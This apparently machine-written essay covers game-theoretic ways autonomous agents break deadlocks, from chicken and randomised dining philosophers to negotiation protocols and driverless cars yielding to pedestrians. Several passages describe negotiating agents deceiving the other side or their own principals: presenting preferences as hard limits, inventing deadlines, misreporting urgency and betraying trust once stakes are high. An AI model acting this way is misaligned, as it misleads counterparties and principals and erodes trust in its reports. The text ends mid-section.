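Two robots from different companies may meet with nothing to decide which should give way. Neither is older, has a more urgent task or is nearer an exit, and their makers never agreed on a rule, so each has to guess what the other will do. Game theorists call this kind of problem chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each driver most wants the other to swerve, but the worst result for both is that neither does.

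### The game of chicken

Suppose robots A and B reach opposite ends of the corridor at the same moment. Each can enter or wait, and must choose before seeing the other's choice. If one enters and the other waits, the robot that waits loses 20 seconds and the other loses none. If both wait, a porter picks one at random to go first, so each loses 10 seconds on average. If both enter, they block each other, and each loses 60 seconds before the porter frees them. The table gives A's loss in seconds, then B's.

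| | B waits | B enters |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 20, 0 |
| **A enters** | 0, 20 | 60, 60 |

The game has two Nash equilibria, and in each, one robot enters while the other waits. When A enters and B waits, switching to entering would raise B's loss from 20 seconds to 60, and switching to waiting would raise A's loss from 0 to 10, so neither gains by changing its choice alone. The same holds with the roles reversed. Each robot prefers the equilibrium in which the other waits, and nothing in the table favours either robot.

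In the third equilibrium, called mixed, each robot chooses at random. If B enters with probability *q*, A loses an average of 10 + 10*q* seconds by waiting and 60*q* seconds by entering. These are equal when *q* is 0.2, so A then has no reason to prefer either choice. The same is true for B when A enters with probability 0.2. When both robots use this probability, each loses 12 seconds on average, and both enter in 4% of meetings.

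A signal that both robots can see would do better. Suppose a light turns green at one randomly chosen end of the corridor and red at the other. A robot that sees red would lose 60 seconds by entering and only 20 by waiting, so it has reason to obey even if nobody enforces the signal. The average loss falls to 10 seconds, and the robots never block each other. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Somebody has to install the light, and each robot must expect the other to follow it.

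The mixed equilibrium is also odd in that each robot's behaviour depends on the other's losses. If A starts to lose 120 seconds in a blockage instead of 60, B's probability of entering falls from 20% to about 9%, while A's stays at 20%. A designer who wants the more vulnerable robot to yield more often therefore can't rely on this equilibrium.

### Why identical agents get stuck

Without the porter, two robots running the same software on the same readings can get stuck. If each predicts that the other will wait, both enter and block each other, and if each predicts that the other will enter, both wait. Further reasoning does not help, because A and B will always reach the same conclusion.

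If both robots yield and then both try again, they end up in a livelock. A five-second pause before re-entering does not help, because both robots pause for the same time, and a longer pause only slows the cycle. Small differences between motors or clocks may eventually give one robot a head start, but it has to be longer than the other robot's reaction time. A tenth of a second is not enough if the robots need half a second to notice each other.

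The robots lack symmetry breaking, which means any way for parties in identical positions to end up acting differently. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that fixed rules cannot provide it for the dining philosophers. They assumed that the philosophers are identical, start in the same state and have no central coordinator. They imagined a scheduler that lets each philosopher take one small step in turn, round after round. If all the philosophers start a round in the same state, they also end it in the same state. No philosopher can therefore get ahead of a neighbour, and since neighbours cannot eat at the same time, nobody eats.

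The proof does not cover philosophers who have names or numbers. Most real robots have serial numbers, but using them to decide who goes first would require a shared rule, which these robots do not have.

### Tossing a coin

Lehmann and Rabin's solution was to let each hungry philosopher choose at random:

1. Toss a fair coin to choose left or right.
2. Wait until the fork on that side is free, then pick it up.
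3. If the other fork is free, pick it up and eat. If it is not, put the first fork down and toss again.

A philosopher never holds one fork while waiting for the other, so the usual ring of waiting cannot form. Without the coin, all five could still lift their left forks, find the right ones gone, put the left ones down and repeat this forever. With the coin, eventually one philosopher's latest toss will be left while the right-hand neighbour's is right. Neither starts with the fork between them, so whoever gets an outer fork first has a good chance of finding the middle one free. If both keep picking up forks, the chance that one of them eats within two more tosses is at least a half.

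Lehmann and Rabin proved that somebody eventually eats with probability one, even if an adversary decides who acts next and can see every past toss. PRISM's *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study for software that checks systems involving chance, cites a time limit proved by Lynch, Saias and Segala. If a hungry philosopher never waits more than one unit of time for a turn to act, then whenever anybody is hungry, there is at least a 1 in 8 chance that somebody eats within 13 units. The average wait until somebody eats is therefore at most 104 units. This limit holds even with the worst possible scheduler, and ordinary waits should be much shorter.

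The guarantee is only that somebody eats. Lehmann and Rabin showed that an unlucky order of turns can starve every philosopher but one. In their "courteous" version, each philosopher signals hunger to both neighbours, and each pair of neighbours records which of them ate last. A philosopher may not start with a fork shared with a hungry neighbour if the philosopher ate more recently than that neighbour. With this rule, every hungry philosopher eventually eats with probability one.

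Random choices also make a system harder to check. Lehmann and Rabin wrote that their proof followed a series of incorrect ones and was "hopefully correct". They also noted that many programmers considered repeatable behaviour necessary for finding faults. An engineer investigating a jam between robots that toss coins can replay it only if the robots recorded their tosses.

### How often a random choice works

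Suppose two robots, A and B, are face to face in the corridor, and in each round each robot independently reverses with probability *p*. The round succeeds if exactly one reverses. The probability that A reverses and B stays is *p*(1 − *p*), and the probability that B reverses and A stays is the same, so the chance of success is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is highest when *p* is 1/2, which gives a 1/2 chance of success. The robots then need two rounds on average, and the chance that they are still stuck after ten rounds is about 1 in 1,000.

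Making both robots more likely to give way does not always help. If each reverses 90% of the time, the chance of success is only 18%, the same as if each reversed 10% of the time.

If each robot reverses with probability *p*, the jam ends in the fewest rounds on average when *p* is one half. But the two kinds of failed round may waste different amounts of time. Suppose a round wastes *h* seconds if both robots stay and *y* seconds if both reverse. The expected total waste is lowest when *p*/(1 − *p*) equals the square root of *h*/*y*. If *h* is 40 and *y* is 10, each robot should reverse two-thirds of the time. The failed rounds then waste an average total of 20 seconds, compared with 25 if each robot reverses half the time.

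These figures assume that the robots choose independently. Two identical machines that start their random number generators from the same value will draw the same numbers and keep making the same choices, so designers should start each generator from a value unique to its machine.

Suppose five robots are waiting at a junction that has room for one, so exactly one must move first. If each enters with probability *p*, the chance that exactly one enters is 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴. This is highest when *p* is 1/5, where it equals 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Metcalfe and Boggs (1976), in *Ethernet*, give the general formula for *n* parties, (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹.

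| Parties | Best chance for each to try | Chance that exactly one tries | Average rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 33% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 5 | 20% | 41% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 10% | 39% | 2.6 |
| Very many | Close to 0 | 37% | 2.7 |

A large group therefore needs hardly more rounds than a small one, provided everyone knows how many are competing. If the five robots think there are only two of them and each tries half the time, the chance of success falls to 16%. If they think there are ten, it falls only to 33%, so a robot that is unsure of the number should guess high.

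### Backing off for longer each time

Metcalfe and Boggs had to solve this problem for up to 256 computers, called stations, sharing one cable. Two messages sent at the same time collide and garble each other. Each station listens before it sends, but this can cause collisions, because stations waiting for the same message to end all start sending when it does.

In binary exponential backoff, a station that detects a collision stops sending and waits for a random time before it tries again. After each further collision of the same message, it doubles its average wait. Waits stay short when the cable has little traffic, and stations don't need to know how many others are competing, because repeated collisions are evidence that many are.

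The method wastes little time if a failed attempt is short compared with a successful one. Metcalfe and Boggs calculated that with 256 stations constantly competing, the cable would still carry successful messages 98% of the time if each message was about 4,000 bits long. If each message took only as long to send as a collision takes to detect, the figure fell to 37%. This is a reason for robots to detect a failed attempt early, before both have driven to the middle of the corridor.

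Random waits can also do better than the 50% limit for two parties, which applies only when each has just two choices in a round. Suppose both robots have reversed out, and each waits a random time of up to 20 seconds before re-entering. If a robot needs 2 seconds to notice that the other has started, they clash only when their waits differ by less than 2 seconds, a 19% chance. If they double the range to 40 seconds after a clash, the chance of another clash is about 10%, so they would clash both times in fewer than 1 in 50 meetings.

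Backoff can put the party that has waited longest at a disadvantage. A message that has collided many times has a long average wait before its next try, so a new message, which starts with a short wait, will often get through first. This is the reverse of ageing, which raises a party's priority as it waits. *Packet-Voice Communication on an Ethernet Local Computer Network* notes that one message can be delayed for an arbitrarily long time even when traffic is light. A designer who uses backoff for robots should therefore cap the wait and have the robots call for help after a set number of failures.

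The method also depends on everyone following it. Metcalfe and Boggs pointed out that a station could take over the cable by refusing to lengthen its waits, but the software in each of their stations prevented this. Robots from two companies don't share software that would prevent it.

### When one concession frees everybody

If two robots enter a junction with room for only one, both fail. In many other jams, only one robot has to give way, and it does no harm if others do too. Suppose five robots have stopped in a ring, each blocking the next. Any one of them can free all five by reversing, which takes it 20 seconds. If none reverses, each loses 60 seconds waiting for a porter. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. It also arises when a street loses power and every household assumes that a neighbour has rung the electricity company.

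Reversing is better for each robot than losing a minute, but it is better still if another robot reverses. In the symmetric equilibrium, each of the *n* robots reverses with the same probability *p*, and reversing and staying put have the same expected loss. Reversing always loses 20 seconds, and staying put loses 60 seconds if no other robot reverses, so the chance that no other robot reverses, (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, must be 1/3.

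| Robots in the ring | Chance that each reverses | Chance that nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 11% |
| 5 | 24% | 25% |
| 10 | 11% | 30% |
| Very many | Close to 0 | 33% |

Adding more possible volunteers makes it more likely that nobody volunteers. Each robot relies on the others and becomes less likely to volunteer, which outweighs the increase in numbers.

In the equilibrium, each robot counts only its own delay. A company that owned all five would want to minimise the total delay, so it should program each robot to reverse about 49% of the time, which leaves only a 3% chance that none does. Each robot's average loss then falls from 20 seconds to about 12. A robot that has to guess whether the others will act should therefore first check whether they share its principal, and volunteer much more readily if they do.

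### Wars of attrition

The robots in these examples choose once per round, but parties in a stalemate can give up at any moment. In a model called the war of attrition, each minute of holding out harms both sides, and the first to quit loses the prize. The biologist John Maynard Smith devised the model to explain contests between animals, and economists now apply it to price wars and lobbying.

The two agents haggling over a delivery slot are in this position. The seller is asking $58 and would accept as little as $40, while the buyer is offering $42 and would pay up to $60. Whoever accepts the other's figure gains $2 and the other gains $18, so getting the other side to give way is worth $16 more than giving way. Suppose each minute of delay costs each side $1.

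Each side is willing either to quit or to continue only when the expected gain from waiting a little longer equals the cost. If the prize is worth *V*, waiting costs *c* per minute and the other side quits at rate *r*, then the expected gain is *rV* per minute, and the two balance when *rV* = *c*. In the symmetric equilibrium, each side therefore quits at the rate *c*/*V*, which is 1/16 per minute here.

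Two sides that each quit at that rate end the stalemate after 8 minutes on average. By then each has spent an average of $8, so together they have spent as much as the $16 prize. Each has an even chance of winning the prize, so on average neither does better than if it had accepted the other's figure at the start. However long they have already held out, the average time remaining is still 8 minutes. Splitting the difference at $50 would have given each side $10 immediately. If they could not divide the prize, a coin toss would give each side the same amount on average.

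In an example from *Wars of Attrition*, the side that values the prize less wins more often, a result Levin (2004) calls strange. The prize is worth 5 to one side and 10 to the other, and each side loses 1 per unit of time. Each must quit at a rate that keeps the other indifferent between quitting and continuing, so the side with the smaller prize quits at a rate of 1/10 and the side with the larger prize at 1/5. The side with the smaller prize therefore wins two-thirds of the time. The reason is the same as in chicken, where each robot's probability of entering depends on the other's losses.

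An agent should not use the mixed equilibrium to decide how long to hold out. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, found that there are always unequal equilibria without randomness. For example, one side may quit at once because it expects the other never to quit. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022), in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information*, found that the mixed equilibrium disappears, leaving only equilibria of this kind, if running costs vary at random even slightly and the two sides would receive different amounts for quitting.

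Uncertainty about the other side's position does not settle who should quit either. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) finds that when each side has private information, a war of attrition generally has a continuous range of equilibria. In some cases, these equilibria differ in how aggressive one side is compared with the other. Two agents could each compute a valid equilibrium and still clash because each picked one in which the other quits first.

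### Conceding in small steps

Bargaining agents can often avoid a war of attrition by giving up a little at a time. Endriss (2006), in *Bilateral Negotiation*, a set of lecture slides, describes the monotonic concession protocol, which Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin named in 1994. Two agents negotiate over a finite list of possible deals:

1. Each agent proposes a deal, at the same time as the other.
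2. If one agent's proposal is at least as good for the other agent as that agent's own proposal, they have a deal. If this is true of both proposals, they toss a coin to choose between them.
3. Otherwise, each agent either makes a concession, which means proposing a deal that the other likes better than its last offer, or repeats its last offer.
4. If both repeat their offers in the same round, the negotiation fails, and each gets the value of having no deal.

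The protocol always ends, because each agent can improve its offer only a finite number of times, but it doesn't specify when an agent should concede. In 1930, the economist Frederik Zeuthen had suggested comparing how willing each side is to risk a breakdown. An agent's risk is what it would lose by accepting the other's offer, divided by what it would lose if the negotiation failed. The agent with the lower risk concedes.

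Suppose A's offer is worth 10 to A and 6 to B, B's offer is worth 4 to A and 8 to B, and a breakdown is worth 0 to both. A would lose 6 of its 10 by accepting B's offer, so its risk is 0.6. B would lose 2 of its 8 by accepting A's offer, so its risk is 0.25. B concedes because its risk is lower.

The economist John Harsanyi gave a reason for this comparison in 1956. A can accept 4 for certain or insist on 10. Insisting gives A at least as much on average if the chance of a breakdown is no more than 60%, since 40% of 10 is 4. B can accept 6 for certain or insist on 8, and insisting is worthwhile only if the chance of a breakdown is no more than 25%. B has less reason to risk a breakdown, so B concedes.

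Zeuthen's rule also says how far to move, which is just enough that the other side must concede next. Suppose the agents have four possible deals:

| Deal | Worth to A | Worth to B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's first offer | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Deal P | 9 | 7 | 63 |
| Deal Q | 6 | 7.5 | 45 |
| B's first offer | 4 | 8 | 32 |

If B offered deal Q, A's risk would be 0.4 and B's would be 0.2, so B would have to concede again. If B offers deal P, A's risk falls to 0.1 and B's is 0.14. A now has the lower risk and accepts deal P.

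Deal P has the highest product of the two values. Rearranging the comparison of risks shows that the agent with the lower risk is always the one whose offer has the lower product. Each concession therefore replaces the offer with the lower product, and the negotiation ends at the deal with the highest. John Nash had derived the same deal from conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet, and economists call it the Nash bargaining solution. Nobody has to decide how A's units of value compare with B's, because if A doubled all its figures, every product would double and deal P would still have the highest.

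The rule can fail when the two risks are equal. Suppose only two deals remain, one worth 10 to A and 6 to B and the other worth 6 to A and 10 to B. Both risks are 0.4, so both agents should concede, and a coin toss between the deals gives each 8 on average. But this makes the last step a game of chicken. If A knows that B will concede, A can repeat its offer and get 10, but if both try this, the negotiation fails and both get nothing.

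Endriss suggests that agents play the mixed equilibrium at that point. In this example, each would concede 75% of the time, so the negotiation would fail in about 6% of cases and each agent would get 7.5 on average. In Rosenschein and Zlotkin's simpler solution, each agent submits one offer, the offer with the higher product wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Neither agent gains by deviating, and no deal is lost, but both have to accept the procedure beforehand.

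With three or more parties, Zeuthen's rule can itself cause a deadlock. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) gives an example in which each agent backs a different deal and measures its risk against the worst offer.

| | Agent 1's deal | Agent 2's deal | Agent 3's deal | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Worth to agent 1** | 10 | 8 | 8 | 0.2 |
| **Worth to agent 2** | 9 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |
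| **Worth to agent 3** | 9 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |

Agent 1 has the lowest risk, so it should concede. But switching to agent 2's deal would hurt agent 3, switching to agent 3's would hurt agent 2, and neither switch would change the others' risks. Agent 1's deal also comes closest to pleasing everybody. Endriss suggests that, among the agents that can make a useful concession, the one with the lowest risk should concede. Agents 2 and 3 would then both move to agent 1's deal.

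Whether the parties can get stuck also depends on what counts as a concession. If a new offer must leave none of the other parties worse off, they may reach a point where nobody can make one. Endriss proved that somebody can always concede until they reach agreement if the offer only has to raise its total value to the others. However, no single party can check that the total has risen, because each knows only its own values.

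### What each side has to know

Tossing a coin requires the least knowledge. A robot only needs to know roughly how many robots are competing and that the others are also choosing at random, not how badly a delay would affect the others.

The mixed equilibrium in chicken requires much more, because each robot must know how long a blockage would delay the other. In the corridor example, A enters 20% of the time because it believes a blockage would delay B by 60 seconds. If the delay would really be only 30 seconds, B loses an average of 12 seconds by waiting and 6 by entering, so B should enter every time. The robots then block each other in 20% of meetings instead of 4%. Current AI systems also have difficulty predicting what the other side will do. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* found that leading language models failed to coordinate with unfamiliar partners even in simple settings,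 partly because they reasoned poorly about what the partner would do.

Private knowledge can sometimes replace the coin. Harsanyi showed in 1973 that behaviour that looks random to an outsider can come from parties acting on private payoffs. Suppose each robot scores its urgency from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and enters only if its score is above 50. In half of all meetings, one score is above 50 and the other below, so the more urgent robot goes first. If both enter, they reverse and raise the threshold to 75. If both wait, they lower it to 25. Each round has a 50% chance of success, as with a coin, but the more urgent robot always goes first. This works only if both robots use the same scale and score themselves honestly.

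Zeuthen's rule requires each agent to know what every deal is worth to the other, and what the other would get without a deal. In the example with risks of 0.6 and 0.25, suppose B has another offer worth 5. B would now lose only 3 if talks broke down, so B's risk rises to 2/3 and A has to concede instead. B could get the same result by inventing the offer if A cannot check it.

Agents can also lie about the work they have to do. In one of Endriss's examples, two postal workers, Ann and Bob, both have letters for the same two addresses, one near and one far. Both walk less if each takes all the letters for one address. The one who goes to the near address saves 4 units of distance and the other saves 2, so if both are honest they toss a coin and save 3 each on average. If Bob hides his letter for the near address, going to the far one appears to save him nothing. Under the Nash solution, Ann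 therefore goes to the far address and saves 2, while Bob goes to the near one, delivers the hidden letter too and saves 4.

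## When an agent should hold its ground

The rules and strategies for breaking a deadlock assume that the agent is free to give way. Often it isn't, because what it would give up belongs to its principal. A hospital that sends a robot to deliver blood samples expects it to wait for other traffic sometimes, but hasn't authorized it to abandon the delivery.

### Concessions that need permission

An agent can usually give up time, its place in the order or its position without asking, because a principal who sends it into a shared space expects to lose a little of each. It needs permission to drop the task or to give away the principal's money, legal rights or private information. A principal could divide the decisions like this:

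| Concession | Who decides | What the agent reports |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting, going second or moving aside | The agent, up to a set delay | An entry in its log |
| A worse price within the principal's limit | The agent | The final price and the offers that led to it |
| A partial result | The agent, if the principal has said which parts matter | What is missing and why |
| A price beyond the limit, a legal right or private data | The principal | A request beforehand, with the time by which it needs an answer |
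| Dropping the task | The principal | What blocked it, what it tried and how it left things |

The effect of a concession matters more than its type. Waiting twenty seconds in a corridor makes no difference to the hospital, but waiting so long that the samples miss the day's last courier amounts to dropping the task. A principal should therefore set a limit on delay as well as on price.

*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as negotiators, records a critical violation if a buyer's agent offers or accepts a price above its limit, or if a seller's agent offers or accepts one below its limit. In the stalemate over the delivery slot, the buyer's limit is $60. The agent has the authority to pay $59, though that would be a poor bargain, but not $61, even if paying it would end the stalemate at once.

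Agents can also claim less authority than they have. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, tracks "preference hardening", in which an agent presents its user's mild preference as an absolute limit or says it lacks the authority to go further. This may win a better price, but it can also create a stalemate. Suppose a buyer would like to pay under $45 and a seller would like at least $55, but both would accept any price from $40 to $60. If their agents present the preferences as limits, no deal will seem possible.

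An agent that needs permission to abandon its task can sometimes clear the way before asking. A delivery robot, for example, can back out of the corridor with the samples still on board and ask from a passing bay, so nobody behind it has to wait for the answer. Other agents can't clear the way without abandoning the task, such as a purchasing agent whose hold on the last delivery slot keeps other buyers out. Its principal should decide beforehand what it may do if nobody answers within, say, two minutes.

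### When the other side demands a forbidden act

Sometimes the other party will let the agent proceed only if it does something it must refuse to do. Nakatsu and Wang (2026), in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, call this a compliance deadlock. They studied it with a team of language-model agents that tried to sell research services to a simulated executive at a cryptocurrency fund. For each message, one model set the strategy, three agents wrote drafts and voted, and another model checked the winning draft against five written rules, one of which forbade the agents to follow outside links or sign confidentiality agreements.

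The executive always sent a link to a confidentiality agreement by the third message and made progress depend on it. Fixed code made the executive's decisions by searching each message for certain phrases, and a language model only worded the replies. The agents declined to use the link in all 15 runs of this scenario, and the talks stalled.

The detector was a simple rule. It reported a compliance deadlock when the executive's reply contained the link and the agents' last message had not repeated it. The software then took three steps:

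1. It deleted the agents' record of the conversation, leaving a single opening sentence of 76 characters. The executive's memory stayed intact.
2. It sent a fixed message, written in advance, that raised the workload of the fund's analysts and offered a trial project at full price.
3. It ended the run with the executive's answer.

Nakatsu and Wang compared this recovery with two alternatives, running each version five times.

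| What happened after detection | Runs that won a meeting | Median model calls |
|---|---|---|
| The run ended | 0 of 5 | 24 |
| The software deleted the record, and a model wrote the next message | 5 of 5 | 27 |
| The software deleted the record and sent the fixed message | 5 of 5 | 24 |

In the middle row, all five messages the model wrote failed an automatic check for required phrases, so the software sent the fixed message instead. The row therefore does not show that a model can end a deadlock with a message it wrote itself. A language model that reviewed the same five drafts had approved four. The check was stricter than the executive's own rule, so some of the rejected drafts might have succeeded.

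The other two rows are also weaker evidence than they seem. The runs without recovery stopped as soon as the detector fired, so those agents never got another try. Nakatsu and Wang had written the fixed message to satisfy the executive's rules, which they published. They did not test the message without deleting the record first, but the deletion cannot have mattered, because the executive's code never read that record and the message was the same either way. The recovery worked because they knew what else the executive would accept, and a real customer seldom publishes that.

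Rewording helped little in a simpler scenario, where the right opening message could win a meeting at once. Agents without the written rules failed in all five runs. Adding the rules and the model that set the strategy gave one success in five, and adding the reviewer and a format check gave two. All three successes came with the first message. In the other runs, the agents kept politely rephrasing an approach that had already failed, and the extra models made those runs 17% to 38% more expensive.

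When another party demands something an agent is forbidden to do, the agent should refuse once, say which act it cannot perform, and ask whether something else would do. If the other party insists, the agent should pass the demand to its principal. The demand may be ordinary, since many real customers want a confidentiality agreement. A rule that is too broad will lose good deals. In that case the principal can sign the agreement or change the rule, but the customer's insistence doesn't give the agent authority to do either.

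Rules can also conflict, so that refusing to break one means breaking another. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports an example from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. A car should not cross a double yellow line, but it should not obstruct traffic either. Waymo's cars now cross the line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. The company settled the conflict for its whole fleet, which is better than leaving each car to settle it while traffic builds up behind it.

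### When yielding invites others to push in

An agent that always gives way may find that others stop giving way to it. Millard-Ball (2016) makes this argument about driverless cars and pedestrians in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*. Pedestrians usually let cars go first, even when they have the right of way, because a driver might be drunk or distracted. A driverless car is neither and follows the law, so a pedestrian can step out and expect the car to stop if it has enough distance to brake.

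Suppose crossing now saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and being hit would be as bad for them as losing 10 million seconds, or about four months. Crossing is then worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below one in a million. Few people would trust an unknown driver that much. But if pedestrians do trust the car that much, they will cross every time, and on a busy street the car may never move.

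This would be bad for the passengers but not necessarily for the city. Millard-Ball suggests that people might switch to walking and cycling in dense centres, and that planners could redesign streets around pedestrians. They could also restrict pedestrians with fences and stricter enforcement of jaywalking laws.

Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, worked out how a car could avoid being stuck. Their model, Sequential Chicken, treats the approach to a crossing point as a series of games of chicken. In each turn, the car and the pedestrian simultaneously choose to move one square or two. The model works backwards from the crossing point to find the best choice for each at every pair of positions. If they are equally far away, each yields with a probability that rises towards a half as they get closer. Once one slows and the other does not, the faster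 one goes first.

Fox and colleagues found that when a car and a pedestrian can signal intent only through their positions, each must keep some chance of not yielding, so a collision is always possible. If the car always yields, the pedestrian's best response is to go first every time.

In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) call it unethical to program a car to hit somebody occasionally. They suggest milder penalties that the car could use more often, such as sounding a horn, spraying water or coming uncomfortably close, but note that the legal status of even these is unclear.

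In 2019, the Scottish Law Commission published responses to a consultation on whether a driverless car should ever be allowed to "edge through" pedestrians, so that somebody who did not move faced some chance of injury. Of the 125 respondents, about 60 were strongly opposed and about 30 were in favour, most of them with conditions. Opponents pointed out that a person who is deaf, blind or unable to move quickly may not be able to get out of the way. This is a serious problem for the theory, because a threat influences only people who notice it and can respond. The Freight Transport Association would have allowed edging only among people who were already moving.

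### Do people take advantage?

Some drivers exploit automated cars' caution, but the evidence is mixed. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) summarises three studies in which people followed automated cars more closely than other cars. One of these, a field experiment, also found that drivers accepted smaller gaps around an automated car, and its researchers attributed both results to drivers exploiting the car's caution. Following closely is weaker evidence of exploitation than pushing in, since a driver may find the automated car's speed easier to predict.

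How people treat an automated car seems to depend on what they know about it. *In the driver's mind* (2024) points out that in two studies where drivers accepted shorter gaps, the researchers had told them how the automated car would behave. Studies in which drivers were not told this found no significant difference, and neither did the paper's own experiment on overtaking in front of an oncoming car. This fits Millard-Ball's argument, which depends on people knowing that the car will stop. It also suggests that exploitation could grow as people gain experience with these cars.

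In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, aggressive drivers took advantage of automated cars more often than of human drivers, while moderate and defensive drivers made the same choices with both. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* found that people crossed more readily in front of automated cars when they expected less risk from them than from human drivers. Some participants said they had crossed "without hesitation".

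Soni and Fox (2026) tested the Sequential Chicken model with a real vehicle that carried a human safety operator, in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of it 20 times. For safety, the vehicle travelled at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and participants had to take small steps. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts and the vehicle in 43%. The closer people got to the crossing point, the more likely they were to have yielded, much as the model predicted.

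The best fit treated a collision as no worse than losing 3 seconds, which shows how little danger people felt. The vehicle followed the model throughout, so the experiment does not show how people would have treated a vehicle that always yielded. But the operator had to make three emergency stops, and the participants involved said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. These few cases support the main claim, because a guaranteed stop encouraged these participants to push in.

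InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* quotes a driver who goes first at stop signs, even out of turn, because she expects Waymo's cars to stop. Waymo has changed how its cars drive. A company manager told Bindley that overly passive cars become disruptive, and that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" so that it could expand in San Francisco.

Relying on a driverless car to stop can be dangerous. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes a journalist who recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to stop at a marked crossing in one week. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old crossing midblock in a school zone, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the US accident investigator.

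### Holding firm without a threat of harm

An agent can discourage exploitation more safely when the worst result is lost time. In the corridor version of chicken, robots A and B each lose 60 seconds if both enter. If A enters in more than a fifth of meetings, B loses less time on average by waiting than by entering. A can therefore yield most of the time and still give B a reason to wait, as long as B has met A often enough to learn the pattern.

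Alternating turns achieves the same without blockages, and karma credits do so among robots that rarely meet the same partner twice. An agent can also make its concession conditional, such as by backing out today in return for going first tomorrow. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) analyses parties who accept a contract and then choose whether to keep it. It proves that conditional compliance remains rational for parties that stick to the plans they adopt, even when the other side might exploit them, and that this approach encourages both sides to comply. But a party might still do just enough to leave the other slightly better off than with no deal. Preventing that may require repeated dealings or outside enforcement.

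### False claims of urgency

If an agent always yields to urgent parties, others have a reason to claim urgency. Economists call a claim "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists cheap talk among the dangers of letting agents from different organisations deal with one another, and gives the example of an agent that misreports its priority or its need for a shared resource. The agent's principal may have promised to deal fairly and may not know about the misreporting.

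In negotiations, false urgency often takes the form of an invented deadline. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* has a category for agents that pressure the other side by claiming, with no support from the negotiation, that this is a final chance or that talks are about to break down. An agent can check such a claim against what it already knows. If the rules allow ten rounds and this is the fourth, "last chance" can at most describe what the other side intends to do.

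Charging a robot to go first makes false claims of urgency less attractive. If going first costs $2, and a delay would cost an urgent robot's owner $10 and an ordinary robot's owner 50 cents, only the urgent robot's owner gains by paying. But what an owner will pay also depends on how much money it has, so a robot carrying a rich company's laundry could go ahead of one carrying a poor clinic's blood. Karma credits, which parties usually cannot buy, reduce this problem.

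Checking claims of urgency can deter lying without penalizing honest parties. Suppose a false claim saves a robot 20 seconds, and the building's manager checks one claim in ten afterwards. If the penalty for a false claim is a delay of more than 200 seconds, lying loses time on average. In general, the penalty multiplied by the chance of a check must exceed the gain from lying. The manager must be able to identify the robot, check records that show whether the delivery was urgent, and impose the penalty.

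An agent that refuses to yield until somebody proves an emergency would be dangerous if the emergency is real. Suppose yielding would delay the agent by 30 seconds, and holding up the response to a real emergency would do as much harm as delaying the agent by an hour. The agent should then yield if the chance that the claim is true is greater than 1 in 120. It can make small concessions even to doubtful claims and report them for checking later.

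Before making a larger concession, an agent should have evidence, such as a signed order from the hospital's dispatch system. The other party's good record isn't enough. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds up trust over many dealings and breaks it when the stakes are highest.

### When backing off is more dangerous

Backing off can itself cause an accident. A robot without rear sensors may back into a nurse who has walked up behind it, whereas staying put would only waste time. Software can do similar damage if it releases data it has only half changed.

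The danger is harder to judge at speed. In the law commission's consultation, the engineering company Amey described a car on a two-lane motorway overtaking a lorry travelling at 56 miles per hour. The car detects a broken-down lorry ahead in its own lane. Amey thought the car might have to break the speed limit to get past the moving lorry in time.

Other respondents disagreed. Phil Goodwin, a transport professor, called it a "folk myth" that speeding while overtaking can improve safety. John Parkin, another professor, pointed out that higher speed leaves less time to react and makes any collision more severe.

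Some rough figures support the critics. Suppose the car is travelling at 70 miles per hour and has to gain 30 metres on the moving lorry before it can pull in. It needs about 150 metres of clear road. Even if it could reach 80 miles per hour instantly, it would still need about 100 metres. With good brakes on a dry road and a half-second reaction time, it could stop from 70 in about 87 metres. So if it has room to speed past, it also has room to stop. Braking could still be the worse choice if another car is close behind, so the agent has to compare both risks.

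Sometimes only one party can prevent a collision. Camara and Fox calculate when this happens from each party's speed and stopping distance. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs about 12 metres to stop. A pedestrian walking at normal speed takes about 1.4 seconds to cross the width of the car, and the car covers about 14 metres in that time. If the car is between 12 and 14 metres away when the pedestrian steps out, the pedestrian cannot get clear in time but the car can still stop, so it must, regardless of who had the right of way or how often people have taken advantage of it.

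### A short decision procedure

An agent that alone can prevent a collision should act at once. In any other jam, it can work through these questions:

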